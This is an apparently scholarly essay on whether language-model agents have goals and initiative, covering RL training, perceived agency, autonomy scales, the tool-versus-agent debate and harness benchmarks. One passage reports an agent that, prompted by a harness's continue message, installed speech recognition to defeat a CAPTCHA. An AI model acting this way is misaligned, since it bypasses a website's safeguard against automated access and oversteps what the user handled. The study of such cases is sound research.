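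In a stricter version of the test, the model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, so both the parts and their names are new. The paper assumes that models can do this but doesn't measure how reliably they do it. The assumption seems safe now that programming agents routinely name new files and refer back to them many steps later.

A defender of the search view could look for the missing human intention somewhere else, and the paper considers four places:

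- The raters who helped to train the model might supply it. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the task too.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to have meaning, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to be temperatures. But another team could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and its output would seem no less meaningful.
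- The person who wrote the prompt might have intended the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random text generator could produce the same prompt by chance.
- The reader might supply the meaning. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, though a reader can also find a sentence in windblown sand.

The answer about the prompt seems better than they allow. The user asked for a new name for a real person, and we naturally take a name introduced that way to refer to whoever fits the facts. The random-prompt case is so far-fetched that our intuitions about it are weak evidence either way.

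Lederman and Mahowald's argument from explanation is stronger. If someone asks what profession Marion Starlight trained for, we can expect the model to answer "law", because Robespierre was a lawyer. The easiest way to predict this and many other answers is to suppose that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Whether easy prediction is enough for a real intention depends on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that such cases are some evidence of beliefs and intentions for anyone who takes that theory seriously. They add that rabbits and spiders have beliefs and desires too, so the conclusion would not imply that a language model is especially clever.

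The example therefore weakens the purpose claim more than it weakens the content claim. Every fact about Marion Starlight came from what people had written about Robespierre, and only the link between the name and the man was new.

### Training for success

The process claim has a more serious problem. Shalizi's description fits the first stage of training well, when developers adjust the weights to make the model's probabilities match those in human text. But much of an agent's competence comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning, when developers train the model on checkable tasks.

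Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task, not for producing text that resembles what people wrote. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to match a payment to an invoice, and the three that succeed all search by amount after the first search fails. Training will make that sequence more common even if no document on the web contains anything like it. After thousands of such tasks, the model is no longer sampling from the distribution of human text.

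Shalizi anticipated part of this in another footnote to his essay, where he says that developers could deliberately teach a model a different distribution from that of its training text. He thinks that training on human ratings already aims at this to some extent, and he finds the question of how to "tilt" the distribution interesting. So the defenders answer that reinforcement learning tilts a distribution that still came from people.

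There is a precise version of this answer. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the original ones. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that training with this penalty is equivalent to updating the original model on evidence, where the evidence is the reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the formula for the distribution that such training aims at:

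new probability of x = (1/Z) × original probability of x × exp(r(x)/β)

Here x is a piece of text, r(x) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that after an empty search the original model either reports "not paid", 99% of the time, or searches again by amount, 1% of the time. The report gets a reward of 0 and the second search gets 1. With a strong penalty, β = 0.5, the factor for the second search is exp(2), or about 7.4, and its probability rises from 1% to about 7%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability rises to 99.6%.

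Both results are tilts of the same original distribution, but with the weaker penalty the system behaves in almost the opposite way. The word "tilt" rules out little, which is a problem for the defenders. A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with suitable rewards the formula can turn its distribution into practically any other, including one that plays perfect chess. Saying that a trained agent samples from a tilted version of human text is therefore true but almost uninformative, unless the tilt is small.

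The penalty is supposed to keep it small. However, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the equivalence depends on the penalty and on training to convergence, and that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. Korbak and Perez were also writing about making models less offensive or harmful, which is a much smaller change than teaching them to complete long tasks.

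### How far does training move the model?

To measure how much reinforcement learning adds, researchers usually give the original model and the trained model the same problems and let each make many attempts. If the original model eventually solves just as many, the training probably made existing solutions easier to reach rather than adding new ones. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, and it is the best evidence for those who defend the comparison to search.

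Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same result using a small open model and 120 problems from an American mathematics competition. With one attempt at each problem, training raised the success rate from 10% to 19%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%.

To find the source of the improvement, they then let the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token whenever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions, yet recovered 90.5% of the gain on a single attempt. Just making the original model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%.

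The original model wrote 96% of the text, as defenders can point out, but the remaining 4% was not text it was already likely to produce. Making the original model's likely text even more likely brought no consistent gain on these problems. Copying the trained model's habits by rule didn't help either. When Zhang and colleagues forced the word "Wait" into the text at fixed kinds of places, the success rate fell to 4.5%. The benefit depended on making particular choices at particular points. The researchers add that none of this proves that training created lines of reasoning the original model could never have produced.

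Even where the original model catches up after 256 attempts, the comparison overstates its ability, because someone has to pick out the correct attempt. An agent that sends an invoice to the wrong customer may not get another 255 tries.

On tasks with several steps, the original model may never match the trained one. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that alternated between reasoning and keyword searches, varying both the number of attempts and the number of steps. On tasks that required combining several results, trained agents solved problems that the original model still could not. The improvement was mainly in reasoning rather than retrieval, which fits poorly with a theory that compares the whole system to search. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) likewise found that the trained model kept its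 lead as the number of attempts grew.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) went further by using tasks that the original model never solved in any of its sampled attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for passing some of a task's tests, and later rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, but was close to 100% by the end of training.

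Defenders of the comparison with search can still say that the skills models combine came from people. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), models may learn to combine skills they acquired from text through reinforcement learning, but it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental work arguing that models trained this way cannot discover entirely original solutions.

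That answer defends the content claim, but not the process claim in its original form. An agent that has learned which combinations of human skills get a task done isn't sampling from a record of what people wrote. It has also had a kind of contact with the world that the search view tends to deny. Farrell argued in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025) that language models don't learn from direct feedback from physical reality, and so can't experiment as children do. A model whose weights change because its program crashed has had some feedback from outside human writing, although a programming test exposes it to much less of the world than a child encounters.

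None of this directly refutes the purpose claim. Farrell and Shalizi write that language models are not optimisers, even though an optimiser adjusts their weights during training, which is a fair distinction. A locksmith files a key until it opens the door, but the finished key has no goal. Natural selection shaped the lac operon in a similar way, by keeping what worked, yet Shalizi is willing to say that the operon has a goal. Natural selection also shaped eggshells, which have none. Unlike an eggshell, the operon detects whether lactose is present and responds. If that is why it has a goal, then how a language model was trained can't settle whether the model has one, and we have to look at what it does when it is running.

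## What counts as acting on one's own initiative?

People tend to take unprompted activity as a sign of a mind. When a dot warns its owner about a clash in the calendar, it is natural to think the dot noticed a problem and wanted to help. An encyclopaedia never gives that impression. Psychologists saw the same tendency in people watching moving shapes, decades before anyone built an assistant.

### Moving without a push

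In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. Nearly all the others described people chasing one another, fighting and hiding.

The film contains many possible cues, so it can't show which of them made the shapes seem alive. Premack (1990), in *The infant's theory of self-propelled objects*, proposed that the basic cue is a change of motion with no outside cause. On this theory, infants sort objects into those that can start, stop or turn without help from another object and those that can't. An infant perceives a cause when one ball hits another and the second rolls away, but perceives an intention when a resting ball starts moving by itself. Premack thought these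 perceptions are built in and don't depend on repeated experience.

A footnote adds a restriction. Premack expected that infants might not see any intention in a bouncing ball if every bounce is identical, even though the ball keeps changing direction. The same restriction might apply to software that sends an email at seven every morning.

Premack's paper is mostly theory, and the experiment it describes used young children instead of infants. One group watched two balls bounce together until one got stuck in a hole and the other freed it. Another group watched the same events in reverse order. Once the children had lost interest, the experimenters swapped the balls' roles. As predicted, the swap revived the younger children's interest much more if they had watched the rescue in its proper order, which suggests they had seen one ball as helping the other. Older children reacted to the swap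 in both versions.

Gergely and Csibra (1997), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, explain the perception of goals differently, arguing that one-year-olds expect an agent to take a sensible route to its goal. In the experiment they were defending, a circle jumped over a barrier to reach another circle. Once the barrier was gone, infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight across, as if the pointless jump surprised them. On this account, the circle appears to have a goal when its route suits the obstacles, whatever set it moving.

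### Assistants that speak first

A clean test of whether people see more mind in an assistant that speaks first would compare two assistants that send identical messages, one unprompted and the other only in reply. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) reports a fairly close experiment. Twelve people, in six pairs, had three ten-minute conversations on Slack with a bot named Swimmy. The bot kept generating possible remarks, scored how strong a reason it had to make each one, and posted those that scored high enough. By changing the threshold and some other settings, the researchers made one version that posted constantly, one that posted whenever it had something relevant to add, and one that mostly kept quiet.

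The median rating for social presence, roughly the feeling of being with someone, was 6 for the chatterer and 5.5 for the quiet version. Participants also rated the quiet version less extroverted. Their other ratings, including how human-like the bots seemed, didn't differ significantly, but a study of twelve people could easily miss a real difference. The chatterer also said more, so the result may reflect the amount of talk more than who started it. Some participants felt the quiet version was too focused on retrieving information, which is close to how the search view describes language models.

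*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) had far more participants but no conversations. In four experiments, 2,702 people read about an AI described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as autonomous led people to see more mind in it, but describing it as sentient had a larger effect. Autonomy had the larger effect, though, on how threatening AI seemed. Being autonomous involves much more than sending the first message, so these results bear on the question only indirectly.

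*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a chatbot that sometimes changed the subject with remarks such as "I'm getting bored, let's switch topics". Users said they took this as the AI deliberately taking over. In *Perceived AGI*, Cochinescu (2026) suggests that unprompted action is one of the main ways a chatbot can seem to have an inner life, but has not yet tested the idea.

Speaking first probably makes a system look more like an agent, though the size of the effect is unknown. That impression can be mistaken, as it was with Heider and Simmel's triangles, which had no intentions and moved only because the film-makers moved them.

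### What computer scientists meant by initiative

Alan Turing (1948) contrasted initiative with discipline in *Intelligent machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. A disciplined machine does exactly what its instructions specify. Turing thought that intelligence needs discipline but that discipline is not enough, and he called whatever else it needs "initiative". Numerico, in *The New Machine*, reads the report as posing a dilemma, because a machine with some initiative will also make mistakes.

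One of Turing's designs was a machine with an incomplete table of instructions. When the table didn't specify the next step, the machine chose one at random. A trainer then gave it a "pain" signal, which cancelled the choice, or a "pleasure" signal, which made it permanent. Initiative here means filling a gap in the instructions, regardless of who speaks first. Turing thought a typical problem requiring initiative was to find a number with some stated property. Someone has asked for the number, but the machine has to work out how to find it. By this standard, the agent in the invoice example showed some initiative when it searched again by amount, even though the bookkeeper had asked the question.

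The other classic statement is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) lists four properties that make a computer system an agent in a weak sense. The system works without direct intervention and has some control over what it does (autonomy). It interacts with other agents or people (social ability) and responds in time to changes around it (reactivity). It is also pro-active, meaning it doesn't only respond to its surroundings but can "exhibit goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative".

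They illustrate this with a scene from an imagined future. A conference emails the user to accept their paper. "Without prompting", the user's digital assistant searches several databases for travel options and soon presents a summary of the cheapest and most convenient. OpenAI could have used nearly the same example to launch dots thirty-one years later. An outside event, the email, still started the work. The work counted as unprompted because the email contained no request to book anything, and the assistant connected it with a trip.

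### An encyclopaedia that emails its readers

Suppose the publisher of an encyclopaedia sends every subscriber one article at seven each morning, without anyone asking for that particular article. It would be odd to say that the encyclopaedia had become an agent. If the publisher's software picked the articles at random, subscribers couldn't predict what they would get, but the encyclopaedia still wouldn't be acting on its own initiative.

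A news alert is a harder case because it responds to events. Someone with a mortgage who asks for an email whenever a story mentions interest rates may receive nothing for weeks and then three emails in an afternoon. This can look like the behaviour of an assistant that waits until it has something worth saying, but the alert would send the same three emails even if the reader had paid off the mortgage that morning or already knew what the stories said.

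In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) discuss xbiff, a small Unix utility that watched a user's incoming mail and displayed an icon when something new arrived. They accept that xbiff was autonomous, since it worked without anyone's intervention, and that it perceived and changed its environment. But they deny that it was an agent, because it couldn't act flexibly to meet its objectives. They say the same about thermostats.

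They also contrast agents with MYCIN, an early program that gave medical advice. MYCIN had no contact with patients. A user typed in the facts and received its advice. It could work through a complicated case but needed a person to supply one, whereas xbiff could act unasked but had only one thing to do. A chatbot without tools is in much the same position as MYCIN. If it could also start unasked, as xbiff could, it would be able to begin conversations. Whether that counts as initiative depends on what happens between the trigger and the message.

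### Four questions to ask instead

Asking whether an AI agent acted on its own initiative combines several easier questions: who or what set the trigger, decided whether to act, chose the means and set the goal. Each can have a different answer, which may be a person, a piece of code or a model's output.

| | News alert | Chatbot | Always-on assistant | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The reader, by choosing a keyword | The user, by sending a message | The owner or developer, through a timer or event; sometimes the model's earlier output | Managers, customers, the calendar or the employee |
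| Whether to act | Nobody at the time, because a rule settled it in advance | The user, though the model may decline | The model, within limits set by code | The employee |
| Means | The programmer | The model, but only in words | The model, from the tools available | The employee, within the firm's rules |
| Goal | The reader | The user, within the developer's instructions | The owner and developer in general terms; the model in particular cases | The employer for the job; the employee for everything else |

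The trigger turns out to matter least. An accountant opens the ledger because it is Monday, and while she is there she spots that the firm has paid a supplier twice. Her colleagues would give her credit for initiative even though the calendar set her going. People depend on alarm clocks, phone calls and hunger to start much of what they do, so a rule that disqualified every action with an outside trigger would leave them with very little initiative. (Some philosophers do want an agent to regulate its own dealings with its surroundings, a condition that Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, lists as interactional asymmetry.)

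Whether to act matters much more. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem and complains that work on agents has concentrated on how to carry out a task once someone has assigned it. In Ferreira's example, a personal assistant receives three signals at about the same time: an urgent warning from a computer system at the user's workplace, messages from relatives about something at the children's school, and a health alert that the user has been still for hours. The warning should come first, the health alert can wait for a pause, and the assistant can summarise the messages later. But if a relative wrote that one of the children was on the way to hospital, the messages should come first, and the assistant might direct the warning to a colleague. The order depends on what the user cares about, and the signals alone don't determine it.

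Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical, but the example suggests testing for initiative by changing the goal, keeping the trigger and the facts the same, and seeing whether the decision changes. For example, a freelancer might tell an assistant, "get me paid as soon as possible". On its next run, the assistant finds a finished job with no invoice and drafts one. If another freelancer with identical emails has told it, "keep my income down until the new tax year in April", the assistant should say nothing about the invoice until April. One trial of each wouldn't prove much, because a model's output varies from run to run. But if the assistant drafted the invoice in 18 of 20 runs with the first instruction and in 1 of 20 with the second, its decision would plainly depend on the goal, whereas the news alert has no way to take such an instruction.

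A thermostat passes a simple version of this test, since turning down the dial changes when the heating comes on, but its designer planned for that change. Presumably nobody wrote a rule to connect tax years with overdue invoices, so the model has to work out what the goal implies for a case that nobody listed. This is roughly what Jennings and colleagues meant by flexibility, and it comes in degrees. A programmer could add rules to the news alert so that it skipped duplicates, waited for office hours and stopped when the mortgage ended. Each rule would make the alert a little more sensitive to what the reader wants, but it still couldn't handle a case the programmer had missed.

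Turing's incomplete table was about the choice of means. An agent can have many means to choose from while doing only what someone has asked. It can also choose when to act without having any choice of means. For example, an assistant might decide for itself when to remind its owner about a bill but have only one fixed reminder to send.

Initiative requires a choice that serves some goal, but the goal can come from someone else. If a manager tells a new bookkeeper to look after the accounts and she chases a late payment the manager had forgotten, the initiative is hers even though the goal came from the manager. Similarly, the freelancer whose dot drafted a forgotten invoice had not asked for that invoice. OpenAI had built the dot to look for ways to help, and the freelancer had chosen what to connect, but it doesn't follow that the initiative was OpenAI's or his.

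So an AI agent that finds a missing invoice can act on initiative in the same modest sense as the bookkeeper, but an encyclopaedia that sends out an article every morning does not. The comparison with the bookkeeper fails when it comes to the goals behind the task. She took the job for her own reasons, perhaps to pay for a course, and can resign when it stops serving them. Finding out whether a model has any goals beyond those it receives requires experiments that leave it without a task.

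### Two kinds of autonomy

The word "autonomy" blurs the same distinction. In engineering it usually means working without supervision, while in ethics and politics it usually means self-government, which includes choosing one's own ends. A dishwasher running a two-hour cycle is autonomous only in the engineering sense. A teenager with strict parents may have firm ambitions of her own but little autonomy in the engineering sense, because she is almost always supervised.

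Most published scales of AI autonomy measure supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's role in each. It shows how an agent at each level would handle the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

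At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and carries out the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads, but asks the user which literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. At level 4 the user is an approver, who supplies passwords and agrees to important steps while the agent makes the other decisions. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only watch the agent or switch it off, and receives a finished report.

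Dots would be at about level 4 for sensitive actions, because they ask for approval. But the level doesn't depend on who starts the work, so it would be the same whether the owner had requested the invoice or the dot had found the gap unasked. Even at level 5, the top of the scale, the agent in the example starts work because a user made a request, and Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request. Their level 1 agent may offer search terms unasked as soon as the user opens a browser.

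This isn't a fault in the scale, which Feng and colleagues designed to help people decide how much control a user should keep. They think developers can choose an agent's level independently of its capability. A very capable agent can stop for permission at every step, and a simple one with only a calculator can run all day in the background. To measure the level, they would let an agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then add help until it succeeds often enough. If the pass mark is 80%, and an agent scores 55% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with consultation, it belongs at level 3. But a weaker model will usually need more help, so the procedure also partly measures capability.

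Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. A different modern scale, by Morris and colleagues, does include who makes the first move. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes its "consultant" level as one where the AI plays a substantial part "only when invoked by a human", and the next level up as a partnership in which the human and the AI coordinate goals and tasks. The consultant on this scale is the AI, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale it is the user.

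Ferreira considers an agent autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation to act on a person's behalf that the person can withdraw. Neither supervision nor the origin of the agent's goals affects this classification. A dot is therefore a delegated agent however long it works alone, because its owner can revoke its permissions. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous because it acts for nobody, even if a programmer gave it the goal of winning.

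People who deal with these systems don't keep the two ordinary senses separate. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025) found that participants saw autonomous agents as more self-interested, with a standardised effect of 0.23. The more self-interested an agent seemed, the more autonomous they judged it to be. An exploratory analysis suggested that perceived self-interest accounted for a small part of the link between the agents' actual and perceived autonomy. Participants apparently took independence as a sign that the agents had interests of their own. That inference is much weaker for software that someone has left running than for a person who works alone.

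## Does the initiative belong to the model or to the software around it?

When OpenAI's dot drafted a forgotten invoice, ordinary code called the model, and the model's output identified the missing invoice. Neither could have done the job alone. Researchers argued over a similar division of labour years before ChatGPT, because some hoped that an AI that only gave advice would be safer than one that acted on it.

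### A map that doesn't drive

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI for assuming that such an AI would be an agent. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that even a very intelligent AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

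In his description, a tool and an agent share the first step and differ only in the second:

```
1. find the action that would best achieve the goal, given the data

2. tool:   display that action and the reasons for it
   agent:  carry out that action
```

Suppose the best way to get invoice 1052 paid is to send a reminder on Friday. A tool recommends the reminder to the bookkeeper, while an agent sends it. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose the tool wherever they can separate working out the best action from carrying it out, as they could in nearly all software of the time. He added that it would be a category error to describe such a tool as "wanting" anything.

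Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, replied that leaving out the last step would remove very little of the difficulty. The tool would still need a model of the world, a grasp of what the user wanted and a way of planning, so a tool and an agent would be much more alike inside than outside. Displaying the reasons is also hard, because a chess program's full reason for moving a pawn may be a search through billions of positions, which nobody could read. Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally stops at suggestions, since a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval.

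They were arguing about safety, but both put most of the intelligence in the step that tools and agents share. If they were right, turning one into the other might not take much work.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will keep turning tools into agents. One reason is that waiting for human approval limits speed. If a program takes a minute to reach a decision and a person takes another minute to approve it, even an infinitely fast program would only halve the total time. The other reason is that a system that can choose what to look up next will often reach a better answer than one that has to work with whatever it receives. Gwern adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has had enough data to learn when to refrain. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a very capable tool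 for the best plan, the best plan may be one that the AI carries out itself.

The arrival of always-on assistants fits Gwern's prediction, but Karnofsky's distinction still applies to them. When a dot prepares an invoice and waits for approval, it is in Karnofsky's tool mode for that one action, until the user's click switches it to agent mode.

### From advice to action

The last step is especially easy for a language model. A car can't follow a route on a screen without much extra engineering, but computers already accept text as commands. "Search the mail for anything about a fee" is advice, but if the model writes the same content as a tool call, a few lines of code can run it. So a system that can output the right next step, both at the start and after each result, needs little more to do office work on a computer.

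Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text. In March 2023, an open-source program called AutoGPT put GPT-4 in a simple agent loop, and the user only had to type in a name, a role and a few goals. AutoGPT became famous very quickly, but it often repeated itself or wandered from the goal.

In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) mention AutoGPT among the systems that people naturally describe as planning and deciding, an appearance they call an "agentic facade". That label was hard to dispute for AutoGPT in 2023, because its software loop supplied everything an agent needed except a model that could reliably choose a useful next step.

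Later models did much better in loops that were hardly more elaborate. The harness mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool for running commands and never shortens the record. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that on a set of real programming problems it scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. In the same survey, GPT-4o, an older model, scored 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of an open-ended loop. A weaker model may therefore do better when a programmer has already made more of the decisions.

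### Taking out one half

A more drastic comparison replaces the model with something that isn't a model. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) has a definition that allows for this. It treats the software as a machine with a state s, which covers everything the harness has stored. Each round has three steps:

prompt = p(s)

completion c comes from M(prompt)

new state = h(s, c)

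The functions p and h belong to the harness. M is whatever answers the prompts. Under the definition, it can be any map from prompts to completions, including an encyclopaedia lookup.

Suppose an assistant has a half-hourly heartbeat, and we replace its model with a program that looks up the prompt's main word in an encyclopaedia. When the timer fires, the harness sends the program a checklist that mentions unpaid invoices, and the program returns the article on invoices. The article contains neither a tool call nor "HEARTBEAT_OK", so the harness delivers it to the owner. The owner then receives the same article every half hour.

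If an encyclopaedia replaced the model, the timer, tools, stored notes and permissions would all still work, but nobody would get paid. If an article about programming contained a well-formed tool call, the harness would run it, but the result would relate to the owner's affairs only by luck.

Without the harness, the model can still answer if the owner asks whether any invoices are missing. It can suggest a sensible plan, such as listing the finished jobs, comparing them with the invoices, and drafting any that are missing, but it can't open the mail to carry out the plan. The computation ends when the answer does, so even if the answer clearly says that someone should check on Friday, nothing will happen then.

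A person could do the harness's job in this second system by typing the model's searches into the mail program, pasting the results back, and sending a message every half-hour to ask whether anything needs attention. She wouldn't need to know anything about bookkeeping. To make the encyclopaedia do the same work, she would have to work out what to do next, which was the model's job.

The harness therefore gives the model the occasion and the means to act, and the model makes choices that fit the situation. Reid and colleagues likewise call the surrounding software "necessary but not sufficient" for a competent agent. But the test doesn't show that the initiative belongs to the model. Neither a violinist nor a violin can play without the other, but we can't tell from that alone which of them is the musician.

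The division between the model and the software around it isn't fixed either. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) describes a small controller, separate from the language model, that determines when to call the model and what context to give it. The researchers tried the same controller with 14 language models without changing their weights. In this design, the language model still writes the suggestion, but the controller decides when to make one.

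### Changing the model, changing the harness

Replacing a model with an encyclopaedia is an extreme swap. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, made more realistic swaps by running five models in each of four harnesses. The table shows how many of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 each model-harness pair solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
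|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The gap between the best and worst scores is 27 to 34 tasks down a column, where the model changes, and 4 to 17 along a row, where the harness changes. The model made more difference here, but not on every benchmark. On TUA-Bench, which covers more general computer work, all five models scored within 4 points of one another in openJiuwen, while Kimi's score varied by 14 points between harnesses.

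The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues defines an agentic language model as "LLM + Harness". Those are the right parts, but the effect of a harness depends on the model. When the harness changes from OpenHands to PI, Claude completes 17 fewer tasks and GPT completes 7 more. PI has only four tools and sets no time limit on commands. GPT usually set its own time limits, and presumably needed less help from the harness.

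Li and colleagues counted only one run of each task, so some of these differences may be luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, estimated how much luck to expect by running seven models in three harnesses and repeating some runs unchanged. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and repeating the same run also changed 13%. The differences between models were far too large to be luck, since the weakest passed 10 to 15 of the tasks and the strongest passed 36 to 38.

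Some pairings of model and harness did make a difference. With one model, a harness called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it didn't continue replies that hit the length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of those two.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) breaks down the variation in results across 8,025 attempts at medical tasks. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness (the software around the model) for 12%, particular combinations of the two for 12%, and chance differences between runs for 18%. The harness mattered more than the model in one comparison, which used tasks that tested memory. This makes sense because storing and retrieving notes is largely the harness's job.

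All these benchmarks give the agent a task, so they measure competence more than initiative. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) tested 23 pairings of model and harness on proactive behaviour. On one of its scores, out of 100, the very small model Qwen 3.5 2B got 14 in Codex, 25 in Claude Code and 22 in OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol got 50 in Codex, and 59 when the researchers let it reason at greatest length. Changing the harness changed Qwen's score by up to 11 points, while switching from Qwen to Sol within Codex raised the score by 36. Sol is far more capable than Qwen, so a more typical change of model would probably have a smaller effect.

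### Who starts the next step?

Scores can't show where each step in a run came from, so Li and colleagues also read some of the runs. They found 192 moments when the agent received a sign that something had gone wrong and responded to it. In 180 of them, the model began the response without prompting from the harness.

One pair of runs shows how much the harness still matters. Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image, and in both the PI and openJiuwen harnesses it ran a script that left the image editor open and waiting for input. PI let the command run, so the model received no further output before the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then worked out that its script had no command to close the editor, checked the image and finished the task. The model fixed the problem itself, but it could do so only because openJiuwen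 had reported the timeout.

In another case, the model's initiative is harder to separate from the software's. GPT-6 Astra was working on a shopping task in three different harnesses when it reached a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. Each time, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of the harnesses ended the run there. The third, openJiuwen, sent its standard message telling the model to continue working on the original task, and later sent it again. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and passed it.

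Nobody had written code for getting past a CAPTCHA, and the standard automatic message didn't mention one, so in that sense the idea was the model's. But the model had been ready to hand the problem to a person, and would have done so without that message. If we had seen only the successful run, we would probably have credited the model with determination that came partly from the software.

The harness can also affect how well an agent follows rules. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), one model complied with banking conduct rules in 93.6% of cases when a reviewer checked its work, but in 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. Another model did not show this effect.

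### Candidates for the agent

An accountant uses her brain to notice a double payment and her fingers to type an email about it, but her colleagues credit her as a whole person. When a model does this through the software around it, it is less clear whether to credit the model, the software or the two together.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people who use chatbots are talking to "quasi-agents". These have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which are roughly states that explain behaviour as beliefs and desires would, whether or not there is a real mind. He then asks which entity has these states, a question closely related to whether the initiative belongs to the model or to the software around it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his candidates and the arguments about each.

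Much of an agent's skill comes from its weights, including habits acquired through reinforcement learning. The model keeps those habits in every harness, which is a good reason to attribute the initiative to it. Chalmers has three objections. A model in this sense is an abstract function, which could exist without anyone running it. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing we talk to seems to. It also behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. For example, one copy of the weights may be demanding a late payment while another writes a letter explaining why the payment isn't due.

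The initiative might belong to a running instance of the model. A particular computer running the model is at least a concrete thing that can act. But a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single machine may handle many conversations at once. Most philosophers who hold this view therefore prefer a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computation takes place. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this to an online shopping cart, which several machines may store and update but which is still one cart that the customer can rely on.

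A service may also switch models mid-conversation. The virtual instance would then end and another would begin, though the user might not notice. Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances, each taking over the conversation from the last.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that none of these persists in the way a person does. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation to the next, which is too little. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also reuses internal results from earlier in the text. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the step after 100 tokens can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. They think these links support the virtual instance, but count against extending it across a change of model.

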